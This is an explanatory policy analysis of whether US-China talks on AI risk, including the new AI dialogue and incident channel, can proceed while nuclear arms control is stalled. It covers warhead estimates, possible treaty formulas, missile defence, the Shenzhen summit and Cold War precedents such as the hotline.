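# Can US-China Talks on AI Risk Continue While Nuclear Arms Control Is Stalled?

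## What is being discussed, and what is not

In September 2026 the United States and China opened a new official dialogue on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which they had already discussed in Geneva in May 2024. When the dialogue opened, no treaty capped either country's nuclear arsenal, and the two governments were not negotiating one. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had expired in February. American and Chinese officials last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and China chose not to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. Officials did meet quietly in 2026 on the sidelines of multilateral gatherings, but to discuss an American allegation that China had resumed nuclear testing.

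Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington on 23–25 September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. HeadTopics' *Xi Jinping and Donald Trump Meet in Shenzhen to Stabilize Trade Relations* (2026) lists all three meetings, and Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) gives the dates of the Washington visit.

In Washington the two presidents agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for the technology. The Chinese foreign ministry describes the same two arrangements but writes "AI" throughout, according to The Straits Times' *What to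 expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Neither the dialogue nor the channel would restrain AI development in either country or include any means of enforcement or verification, according to a 2026 analysis in War on the Rocks, an American defence and foreign policy publication. The two governments are not planning to share technology either. After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was well ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected neither technological cooperation nor comprehensive AI governance to be on the agenda.

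Trump has since made one remark that points the other way, telling reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) adds that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Without a text, the remark is weak evidence that either government has accepted a limit.

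### Arms control and the alternatives to it

Arms control means agreed limits on the number, type, testing or deployment of weapons, usually with some way to check compliance. New START, for example, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and let each country send inspectors to the other's bases.

Risk reduction means steps that make accidental or unintended war less likely without limiting weapons. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, two offices that exchange official notices. If one country gives notice of a missile test, the other is less likely to mistake the launch for an attack.

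A confidence-building measure is a voluntary exchange of information, or a rule of conduct, meant to make rivals less likely to misread each other. For example, under the Vienna Document, last revised in 2011, states in Europe and North America tell one another about the size and activities of their armed forces.

A crisis channel is a standing arrangement for reaching the other side quickly when something goes wrong. The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. American leaders used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to keep the Soviet Union from misjudging US actions.

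These categories overlap. War on the Rocks counts the hotline as a confidence-building measure, and hotlines and information exchanges are both risk-reduction measures. For the AI talks, the important distinction is between agreements that limit weapons and those that don't.

An agreement that limits weapons is much harder to reach. Each government has to give up something it might want in a war and let a rival check that it has done so. The two also have to agree on which weapons count and whether the resulting balance is fair, which is difficult when one arsenal is much larger than the other. A phone link or an exchange of notices raises none of these problems, because the two sides need only share a wish to avoid a war that neither chose. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 but did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

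But such arrangements are easy to abandon. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information under the Vienna Document. War on the Rocks also warns that officials can come to treat negotiating confidence-building measures as an end in itself and lose sight of the security benefit they sought.

AI would be difficult to limit even if the nuclear deadlock ended, so the deadlock does not fully explain the absence of limits on AI. The same analysis gives several reasons for the difficulty: AI has civilian as well as military uses, cheating would be hard to detect, governments do not want to disclose what their systems can do, and nobody yet knows how large the military advantage will be.

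### Nuclear command and control, second strike and strategic stability

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, sensors, computers and communications a country uses to detect a nuclear attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. In a simplified case, a satellite picks up the heat of a launch, officers judge whether the signal is real, advisers set out options, a leader decides, and a coded order goes to a submarine or missile crew. AI could be used at several points in this chain without being given the power to launch weapons, for example to sort the warning data or draft the options. War on the Rocks raises the possibility that a false output at such a stage could distort a government's view of an impending threat.

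Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Missile submarines are the usual example, because an attacker cannot easily find and destroy them all at once. A government confident of its second strike can wait when it receives warning of an attack. One that expects to lose its weapons in the first hour has a reason to fire early, or to build more weapons in peacetime.

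In American usage, strategic stability is a nuclear policy term for a state in which neither side gains by striking first or by racing to arm. The Arms Control Association, for example, uses "strategic stability dialogue" to mean the nuclear weapons talks that Washington broke off with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine.

Chinese officials often use the same term to describe the whole relationship. In Shenzhen, Xi spoke of building a "constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability" and raised trade, drug control, AI and Taiwan, among other subjects, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Wu Xinbo, head of the Institute of International Studies at Fudan University, told the state-run newspaper that American handling of Taiwan "bears directly on strategic stability".

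The difference matters in practice because both governments now endorse documents that use the phrase. Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the Chinese account cited in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. An American official might expect such a plan to deal with nuclear forces, while a Chinese official could consider it complete without any nuclear content. On the Chinese reading, an arms sale to Taiwan can damage strategic stability even though it does not change the nuclear balance.

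The joint declaration that Trump, Xi and Russian president Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen has the same ambiguity. In it, they committed themselves to "maintaining strategic stability". That evening, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described the aim as strategic stability in relations between major powers, according to UDN's *中俄美元首會晤 中國外長：大國加強溝通符合世界期待* (2026). Anyone drafting a text that uses this term should settle which meaning applies.

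### The official tracks in early December 2026

Officials from the two countries meet, or have promised to meet, on the following tracks.

| Track | Who runs it | Stated purpose | Latest known meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI Dialogue (for China, the AI dialogue) | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI | September 2026, in the United States; a session reported for 27 November is unconfirmed |
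| AI incident channel | Not known | Warn the other side of serious AI incidents | None known; the presidents agreed to create it in September |
| Military channel: maritime consultations | The two militaries | Improve safety at sea and in the air | 18–20 November, Shanghai |
| Military channel: crisis working group | The two defence departments | Strengthen communication and avoid miscalculation | 2–3 November, Washington |
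| Three-way nuclear risk dialogue | The United States, China and Russia; lead officials not known | Reduce nuclear risks and prevent the spread of nuclear weapons | None known since the announcement on 19 November |

Economic officials run the AI dialogue. The Chinese commerce ministry said the first session took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The Taiwanese news outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* names Bessent and He as the leads. On 8 October, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet, and its spokeswoman told him to ask the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. This arrangement links the AI talks more closely to disputes over tariffs and computer chips than to those over warheads.

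Bessent set out the American aims in a speech on 10 November, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* is a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, and cites people involved in the Chinese negotiations. It proposes that the two governments first agree on what counts as a major risk, and then on which incidents they must report, how quickly, with what information and what happens if they fail to report. It also proposes including AI in the wider exchanges between the two countries and hearing from more countries.

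Arab 48 reported that the White House document on the September summit does not specify how the incident channel will work, which agencies will manage it or which incidents would call for its use.

It is also uncertain whether the next AI exchange took place. The White House had promised it "by November 2026". UDN reported that the two sides had settled on 27 November, a date that no other known report gives. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column in a Chinese business publication on what the talks should take up next, still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. No official account or news report of the session is known. The officials may have met without publicity or postponed. The presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that was separate from the officials' session UDN described.

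The military channels are better documented. Global Times (2026) reported that Shanghai hosted the maritime consultations, which are regular meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. The navy of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, said the two sides had reviewed how their ships and aircraft were following agreed rules for encounters. The crisis working group, formally the Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group, had held its fourth meeting in Washington earlier that month.

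The three-way dialogue is officially about risk reduction and does not make up for the stall in nuclear arms control. The Arms Control Association notes that the joint statement contains no steps toward limits on arsenals. Wang said only that China would follow up with the other two countries through working-level contacts.

### Three meanings of "proceed"

The question is whether the United States and China can proceed with talks on AI risk while no agreement limits their nuclear weapons and none is being negotiated. "Proceed" can mean three things.

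"Continue" can mean that the two sides keep meeting. This is the easiest meaning to check, because meetings have dates, places and participant lists. By this standard, the military channels were continuing in November 2026. The new AI dialogue had met once, in September, and its second session was unconfirmed.

Continuing can also mean that the talks produce commitments worded precisely enough for each government to tell whether the other has kept its word. Regular meetings do not guarantee this. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in China that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. The understanding appeared in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It is hard to hold a government to an oral understanding reported by the other side.

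Finally, it can mean that the talks lower the risk of war. The meetings and commitments matter because of this effect, but it is the hardest to demonstrate, since nobody can observe whether a war would have happened without them. The available evidence is indirect: whether leaders used a channel in an emergency, whether the message arrived in time and whether the other side believed it.

Regular meetings, agreements and crisis channels can each succeed or fail separately. Officials could meet every quarter for years and agree on nothing. They could also sign a pledge that neither side can verify and that doesn't change how either military operates. A crisis channel can be useful even when the wider relationship is poor. In October 2016, President Barack Obama used the link to Moscow to warn Putin about cyber-enabled interference in the American election, while the two governments were at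 odds over Ukraine and Syria.

The nuclear stalemate may also affect meetings, commitments and the risk of war differently. Meetings need little more than political permission, which either president can give or withdraw for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. A commitment about AI in nuclear command and control would be harder to reach because it involves systems that both governments keep secret. The risk of war depends partly on the two countries' arsenals, which talks on AI do not change.

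## Why nuclear limits are out of reach for now

The United States has about six times as many usable nuclear warheads as China, and Russia has more than either. A limit that preserved this gap would commit China to a permanently smaller arsenal, while one that closed it would require the United States to give up most of its warheads. The United States would then fall far behind Russia unless Russia made similar cuts. The United States and China also disagree about missile defence and about how much each should reveal. Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised only further dialogue.

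### How many warheads each country has

Analysts publish two totals for each country. The military stockpile consists of warheads that the armed forces hold for use. The total inventory adds retired warheads that are still intact and awaiting dismantlement. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a Federation of American Scientists page that they have since updated, give these estimates for 2026:

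| Country | Deployed warheads | Military stockpile | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |

Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bomber bases. The American figure includes about 100 bombs at bases in Europe.

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), matches these estimates of the Russian and Chinese stockpiles. This is weak confirmation, because the same analysts produce both sets of estimates. The American estimate is the firmest of the three because Washington declassified its stockpile total of 3,748 warheads as of September 2023, and the analysts subtracted later retirements. China releases no comparable number, so they infer its arsenal from its missile forces and from the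 plutonium and highly enriched uranium it has probably made. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, some 200 more than the analysts' estimate.

Press reports often mix the two totals. Reuters' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard* gives about 3,708 warheads for the United States, a stockpile figure from 2023, and 5,420 for Russia, a total inventory. This makes the United States look much further behind Russia than it is. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* says the American and Russian "stockpiles" each hold more than 5,000 warheads, although over 1,000 in each country are retired. Yeni Şafak's *Trump says nuclear powers need only 'about 10' weapons* reports that Trump used different numbers again before the summit, giving 4,000 for the United States, 3,800 for Russia and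 400 to 500 for China.

In 2022 the Pentagon projected that China would have about 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2025 assessment kept that projection. But the Pentagon also found that China's stockpile had stayed "in the low 600s through 2024" and that production had slowed, according to *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026). Schneider distrusts the Pentagon's record on this subject and quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, who said in 2025 that China had outpaced every earlier American estimate.

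SIPRI's estimate of China's arsenal rose by only about 20 warheads during 2025. To reach 1,000 by 2030, China would have to add roughly 75 to 95 a year. That pace is possible, since the Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. Kristensen and colleagues caution that the outcome depends on how many silos China builds, how many warheads each missile carries and how much fissile material China produces.

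### Four formulas, worked through

The table below applies four possible agreements to the military stockpiles. The top row shows 2030 without an agreement, if China reaches 1,000 warheads and the other two countries' stockpiles don't change.

| Formula | United States | Russia | China | US warheads per Chinese warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, 2030 | 3,700 | 4,400 | 1,000 | 3.7 |
| Freeze at 2026 levels | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 | 6.0 |
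| Equal ceiling of 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | up to 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Everyone cuts by half | 1,850 | 2,200 | 310 | 6.0 |
| US cuts 2,000, China stops building | 1,700 | 4,400 | 620 | 2.7 |

Under a freeze, the United States would keep all its warheads but lose the option of moving some of the roughly 1,930 it has in storage onto missiles and bombers, a step that New START had restricted. China would forgo 380 warheads that the Pentagon expects it to build, and would stay at one-sixth of the American level. In *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction*, Peach (2026) describes a July 2025 Track II meeting, an unofficial discussion between scholars and former officials. Chinese participants said that people in China already saw the existing force as too small even for minimum deterrence.

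An equal ceiling of 1,000 warheads would shift the burden to the United States and Russia. The United States would eliminate 2,700 warheads, or 73 per cent of its stockpile, and Russia 3,400. China could add 380 and would gain formal equality with both. In return, China would promise to stop at the level the Pentagon already expects it to have in 2030. If Russia refused to join, the United States would have 1,000 warheads against Russia's 4,400. Even if Russia joined, the United States would face a combined 2,000 Russian and Chinese warheads.

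Cutting every arsenal by the same percentage looks more even-handed, but it would shrink a force that China already considers too small. Trump had a similar cut in mind when he told Reuters how hard it is for a country with 4,000 weapons to say "we'll give up half". Halving both arsenals would remove 1,850 US warheads and 310 Chinese ones. The ratio between them would stay the same, and the United States would still have three times as many warheads as China has today.

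The American cut of 2,000 comes from Trump, who told Fox News on the morning of the summit that when he asks China to stop building, China asks whether he will give up 2,000 weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. A cut of that size would shrink the US stockpile by 54 per cent to 1,700 warheads, well under half of Russia's total, while China would give up only future growth.

The choice of total matters because the United States has about 1,342 retired warheads. If those counted towards the 2,000, it would need to remove only 658 usable warheads and would keep 3,042. China would have little reason to accept this, since the United States plans to dismantle the retired warheads anyway. It is also unclear how firm the request is, because it rests on Trump's word. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026), the state news agency's account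 of the meeting, contains no such offer.

No formula suits both governments, because China would stay behind under proportional limits and the United States would lose its lead under equal totals. Unequal ceilings that narrowed the gap would still draw objections from both. With 2,500 warheads for the United States and 1,000 for China, for instance, Washington would have to cut 1,200 while China's arsenal grew, and Beijing would have to sign a treaty that made it the lesser power.

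What a treaty counted would also affect which country it constrained most. China keeps most of its 620 warheads in storage, apart from their missiles, and could deploy all of them without exceeding New START's old limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. A limit on launchers for intercontinental missiles would constrain China much more, since SIPRI estimates that it had more of these launchers than either the United States or Russia in January 2026. Counting short-range weapons would constrain Russia most, since it has about ten times as many as the United States, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026).

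### Disagreements that numbers do not settle

China has a policy of no first use, meaning it would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack. It also has a policy of minimum deterrence, meaning it keeps only enough weapons to deter such an attack. Peach points out that "enough" is subjective. It depends on how many warheads would survive an American first strike and get past American defences, so improvements in American forces can raise the number China thinks it needs. American participants in the 2025 talks doubted whether China would keep either policy as its arsenal grew.

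The dispute over missile defence follows from this. Golden Dome, which Trump announced in 2025, is a planned system of interceptors on the ground and in space. IENE's *Xi and Putin Signal United Front Against US in Beijing Talks* (2026) puts its cost at $175 billion.

An example with invented percentages shows why missile defences would worry a country with a small arsenal. Suppose an American first strike destroyed 90% of China's 620 warheads, and interceptors stopped half of the 62 that China had left to fire back. Then 31 would get through. If China had started with 1,000 warheads, 50 would get through at the same rates. A Chinese planner who expects better defences therefore has a reason to want more warheads and to reject any treaty that limits warheads but not interceptors.

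China also fears that interceptors in space could attack its satellites. In May 2026, days after Trump's visit to Beijing, China and Russia jointly called Golden Dome a "clear threat" (Wang, *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability*). American participants in the 2025 talks accepted that the system could be destabilising, but added that it would be expensive and slow to build, and was unlikely to work before Trump's term ended. This offers Beijing limited reassurance because it is deciding now how many missiles to have in the 2030s.

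But limits on Golden Dome might not end the build-up. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, argues that its main cause was a belief in Beijing that apparent Chinese weakness invited American assertiveness. According to Semafor's summary of his argument, China wants to undermine American confidence in US dominance. If he is right, a larger arsenal would have political value to China whatever the United States did about interceptors. The Chinese government, quoted in The Wire China, denies that it has ever engaged in a nuclear arms race or ever will.

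Negotiators may have trouble finding out which explanation is right. Zhao also notes that many senior Chinese officials and experts do not know their own government's nuclear strategy. An American delegation could therefore get sincere answers from people who have never seen the plans.

Secrecy helps protect China's small nuclear force, because the United States cannot be confident of destroying all the weapons if it does not know how many there are or where they are. AI tools that help find missiles and submarines make China more reluctant to reveal anything. A treaty would require China to declare its warheads and let foreigners check the declaration. Without those checks, the United States would have little reason to sign, since it could not tell whether China was complying.

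When a Fox News interviewer asked Trump whether he would offer inspections in the United States, Russia and China, he said he thought that would be fine, according to the Russian news site Life's *Трамп допустил инспекции, если РФ, КНР и США будут сокращать ядерные арсеналы*. Reciprocal inspections would still be riskier for China, because an inspector's report would reveal a larger share of its few hundred warheads than of the several thousand American ones.

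**Allies and Russia.** The United States promises to defend allies in Europe and Asia, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and has not ruled out using them first. China has no comparable network of allies to reassure. Deep American cuts could lead Japan or South Korea to doubt that promise and consider weapons of their own. Neither country took part in the Shenzhen meeting. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) warns that American concessions to Chinese territorial claims in the Pacific could also encourage proliferation in the region.

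The United States also has to plan for Russia. Russia and China together have about 5,020 stockpiled warheads, against 3,700 for the United States. The two are not certain to fight on the same side, but American planners have to consider that one might exploit an American war with the other. This makes a limit agreed only with China hard for any American president to accept, and it lets Russia in effect block deep American cuts.

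### The end of New START and the dispute over testing

New START's expiry in February 2026 weakened the American case for limits on China's nuclear weapons. Putin had offered to keep observing the treaty's central limits while Russia and the United States worked on a replacement. Daryl Kimball, the executive director of the Arms Control Association, writes in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that Trump turned the offer down, but IENE reports that Trump never responded. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that included China, but as of December Washington had not opened negotiations with Russia or China.

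Washington is therefore asking China to accept a kind of limit that no longer applies to the United States. China and Russia criticised the treaty's expiry in their May statement. The United States and Russia stopped exchanging data on their deployed warheads in 2023, and neither now has a treaty obligation to resume. Outside analysts' estimates of all three arsenals are likely to become less certain, which would make it harder to agree on the starting figures for any formula.

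In a separate dispute, the United States used the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in early 2026 to accuse China of conducting secret nuclear tests. Chatham House describes the alleged tests as low-yield, meaning small explosions. China denies the accusation, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, could not substantiate it.

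The organisation's finding does not rule out a Chinese test. A very small underground explosion may produce a signal too weak for distant stations to identify, and the organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspected site because the treaty has not entered into force. Neither the United States nor China has ratified it. The public evidence is therefore too weak to confirm either the accusation or the denial.

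Chatham House warned before the May summit that pressing the allegation too hard could end the talks early. The United States is also in a difficult position because, as Peach notes, Trump ordered in October 2025 that American nuclear testing resume. If either country returned to open testing, the other would have less reason to hold back. The quiet meetings American and Chinese officials held about the allegation during 2026 were therefore worthwhile, even though they did not address limits on arsenals.

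### The Shenzhen summit

Trump, Xi and Putin met for about 80 minutes at a villa in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. It was the first time the leaders of the three countries had all met together in person. Trump had pressed to put nuclear weapons on the agenda, and in his opening remarks he spoke of reducing their number and lowering the risk of their use.

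The joint text has four numbered points, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full:

- The three countries committed to reforming the United Nations.
- They plan to increase the production and supply of refined petroleum products.
- They agreed that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction and stressed the immunity of state officials.
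- They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and said they would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

All three governments published versions of the text. According to Ozimek, these differed mainly in the order in which they listed the leaders and countries, so there is at least no dispute about what the three presidents endorsed.

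The nuclear point is two sentences long and gives no date or agenda for the dialogue and no rank for the officials who will attend. The leaders left out warhead numbers, New START, nuclear testing, missile defence and inspections. They also left out AI, although Putin told the meeting that Russia was ready to strengthen international cooperation on AI governance. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismisses the text as worthless, pointing out that a declaration on peace names none of the wars in Ukraine, Iran, Gaza or Sudan.

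Most of the nuclear language is old. Ronald Reagan said in 1984 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and he and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly adopted the sentence in 1985. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France repeated it in a statement in January 2022, weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They also named a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal, which the Shenzhen text does not. Kimball adds that the same five countries have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

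The promised dialogue is still more than the three largest nuclear powers had before, because it commits their leaders by name to three-way talks. Kimball calls the outcome useful but badly insufficient. He proposes that the three countries, with Britain and France, freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to existing long-range missiles and bombers. A freeze would stop the competition from getting worse while they negotiated. It would also keep China at the six-to-one disadvantage in the table above, so Beijing would probably want something in return, such as limits on Golden Dome.

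At the meeting, Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges among the three countries, open channels at every level, and mechanisms for crisis communication and prevention. TASS's *China, Russia, and the US should maintain regular high-level exchanges* quotes his reason: without communication, "minor frictions could escalate into major conflicts." The mechanisms would require no cuts or declarations of warhead numbers, which makes them far easier for China to offer than a limit on weapons. But they are not in the joint declaration, and Xi gave no details of who would run them or when they would be used. The other two governments have not publicly adopted the proposal so far.

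On the flight home, Trump told Reuters that he loved the concept of nuclear limits but that "it's a very hard thing for me as a president to do". He said Xi agreed with the concept and that he would keep raising the subject. The next day he again described China's build-up as "hot and heavy", according to AP's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* (2026). His remarks suggest that part of the obstacle is in Washington, since he was unwilling to promise a cut of 2,000 weapons even though he had said that a country needs only about ten.

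### Has China dropped its demand for prior cuts?

For years China has said that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts to their nuclear arsenals before it will discuss limits on its own. In Shenzhen, Xi restated China's established policy that countries should prohibit and destroy all nuclear weapons over time. The Arms Control Association noticed that his published remarks did not repeat the demand for prior cuts, but Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that China still insists on them.

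These reports are compatible. Kang describes a long-standing policy and cites no Chinese official who restated it at the summit. The Arms Control Association describes what Xi left out of one set of remarks but does not claim the policy has changed. Xi was also hosting a meeting about peace, where publicly demanding that his two guests disarm first would have been out of place.

If Trump's story about the 2,000 weapons is accurate, it suggests that China still wants a large American cut but would stop building in exchange. That would differ from China's traditional position, which requires the United States and Russia to act before China discusses limits at all. The two sides could negotiate over such an exchange, but Trump's remark is too vague to show that China has offered one. He did not say who made the request or whether Russia would have to cut too.

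The safest reading is that China's policy has not changed and that Xi chose not to press it in public. American officials can easily test this by asking, in the working-level contacts that Wang Yi promised after the summit, whether China would discuss any limit before the United States and Russia make cuts. An on-the-record yes from a Chinese official, or a Chinese decision to resume the bilateral nuclear consultations it suspended in 2024, would be much better evidence of a change than Xi's silence.

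## Whether AI talks should depend on nuclear talks

China will not discuss limits on its nuclear weapons, so American officials have to decide how to approach AI talks. They could insist on nuclear talks first, hold the two separately, or use AI talks to help start nuclear ones. The first option is a form of linkage, which means making contact or progress on one subject depend on the other side's conduct on another.

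The historical record supports keeping AI talks separate from nuclear talks. In 1984, American and Soviet officials agreed to improve their hotline even though the Soviets had walked out of nuclear negotiations. In 2024, China suspended nuclear consultations with the United States, yet months later Xi agreed with President Joe Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

### The case for each approach

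One argument for putting nuclear talks first is that an AI failure would do the most harm if it led to a nuclear war, and the damage from that war would depend on the two countries' arsenals. Another is that AI talks could make the US-China relationship look safer than it is while China adds warheads.

Some American officials also doubt that talks with China on technology benefit the United States. According to a May 2026 report in the Los Angeles Times, Washington now believes earlier deals on China's entry to the World Trade Organization and on cybersecurity put American companies at a disadvantage. An official who expects the same from AI talks might want something in return for holding them, and Chinese agreement to discuss nuclear weapons would be an obvious request.

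A threat to withhold talks works only if the other side wants them more than the side making the threat. In 2024, Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as theoretical, so they would have lost little if the Americans had stayed away. Both governments have since become more worried about advanced AI. That gives Beijing more reason to talk, but Washington would also lose more by refusing.

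The Pentagon once applied a mild version of this pressure. From 2004 to 2019, American and Chinese experts, and officials attending in a private capacity, met 22 times in Beijing and Hawaii to discuss nuclear policy. *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020) reports that a Pentagon agency spent about $5 million on the meetings. The agency ended its support in 2019 because fewer Chinese participants were coming and China would not agree to official talks. In late 2020, it was still unclear whether official talks would resume. The sum was small, so the episode is weak evidence of what stronger pressure could achieve.

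China has its own conditions for strategic talks. Jingdong Yuan, who directs the China and Asia security programme at SIPRI, writes in his introduction to Liu (2024), a Chinese security scholar's account of unofficial nuclear talks, that China wants a sound political relationship first. He adds that many interruptions to talks followed American arms sales to Taiwan or contacts with Taiwanese officials. If Washington also made AI talks depend on nuclear ones, the two governments might have to settle a dispute over Taiwan before they could discuss an AI accident.

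Separate talks would avoid this. *Enhancing US-China Strategic Stability in an Era of Strategic Competition* (Kim, 2021) collects essays by six American and six Chinese experts on nuclear forces, missiles, space, cyberspace and AI. Many of them wanted to protect talks on these subjects from changes in the wider relationship. In May 2026, Sun Chenghao, a senior fellow at Tsinghua University, made a narrower suggestion to the news agency AFP. He said the two countries could improve the atmosphere of the AI talks by discussing exports of advanced chips elsewhere, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

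Keeping AI talks strictly separate from nuclear talks can make it harder to discuss subjects that belong to both. AI in a missile-warning system is one such subject, and each delegation could claim that it belongs in the other meeting. Separation also works only if both governments agree to it, because either can raise an unwelcome subject or cancel a session.

Using AI talks to start nuclear talks would address this overlap directly. Before the May 2026 summit, Chatham House proposed that one government share its analysis of how a particular military system, especially one that uses AI, might lead to nuclear escalation, and that the other comment on it or correct it. For example, American officials might explain why they fear that a Chinese AI tool could mistake a satellite fault for an attack, and Chinese officials might describe how officers check the tool's output. Chatham House thinks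 such an exchange could be a first step towards a dialogue on strategic stability.

Such a dialogue would have much to clear up. According to Liu, the American participants in the unofficial talks seemed unwilling to accept that both countries should have a second-strike capability. The Chinese scholars feared that this meant Washington might one day consider a first strike or use the threat of one as blackmail. Liu argues that the two countries need a shared framework for analysing such questions, as Washington and Moscow had during the Cold War.

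Beijing could see the AI talks as an indirect way to limit its weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap". There is also little sign that this approach works. The meetings in Beijing and Hawaii covered AI and other new technologies as well as nuclear weapons, but they did not lead to regular official talks. China also did not return to nuclear consultations after the 2024 statement on human control.

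### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

The 1963 hotline could not have depended on nuclear limits, since none existed yet. The United States and the Soviet Union each promised to deliver messages from the other's leader promptly to their own. A State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes the hotline deal as the first US-Soviet agreement to concretely recognise the dangers of modern nuclear weapons.

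Washington used the hotline during the 1967 Middle East war because it worried that Moscow might misread the movements of American warships in the Mediterranean. The hotline was used again in the 1973 war, a year after the first limits on long-range missiles took effect. It was usable with or without arms control, although nobody can tell whether either war would have spread without it.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been harassing one another in what an American admiral called "games of chicken", and a collision could have started a fight. The agreement set rules of conduct for the two navies and, according to the Federation of American Scientists, provided for three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. The navies were to report incidents through their attachés in the two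 capitals and meet every year to review how the agreement was working. A 1973 protocol banned simulated attacks on non-military ships.

*Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016), an article by an American naval historian, reports that the number of incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first decade. *Beyond Competition*, a Chinese analysis published by the Wilson Center, an American research institute, is more sceptical. It argues that both governments wanted to reduce incidents in ways that suited their wider military aims, and that the agreement did not ease the tension between them. Both assessments can be right, since hostile navies can agree to stop risking collisions.

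The annual review survived a serious crisis in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the agreement several times around the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how a Pentagon legal adviser argued against this, warning that the Soviets could call a delay a breach of the agreement and demand a new negotiation. He added that the review was the proper place to complain about violations.

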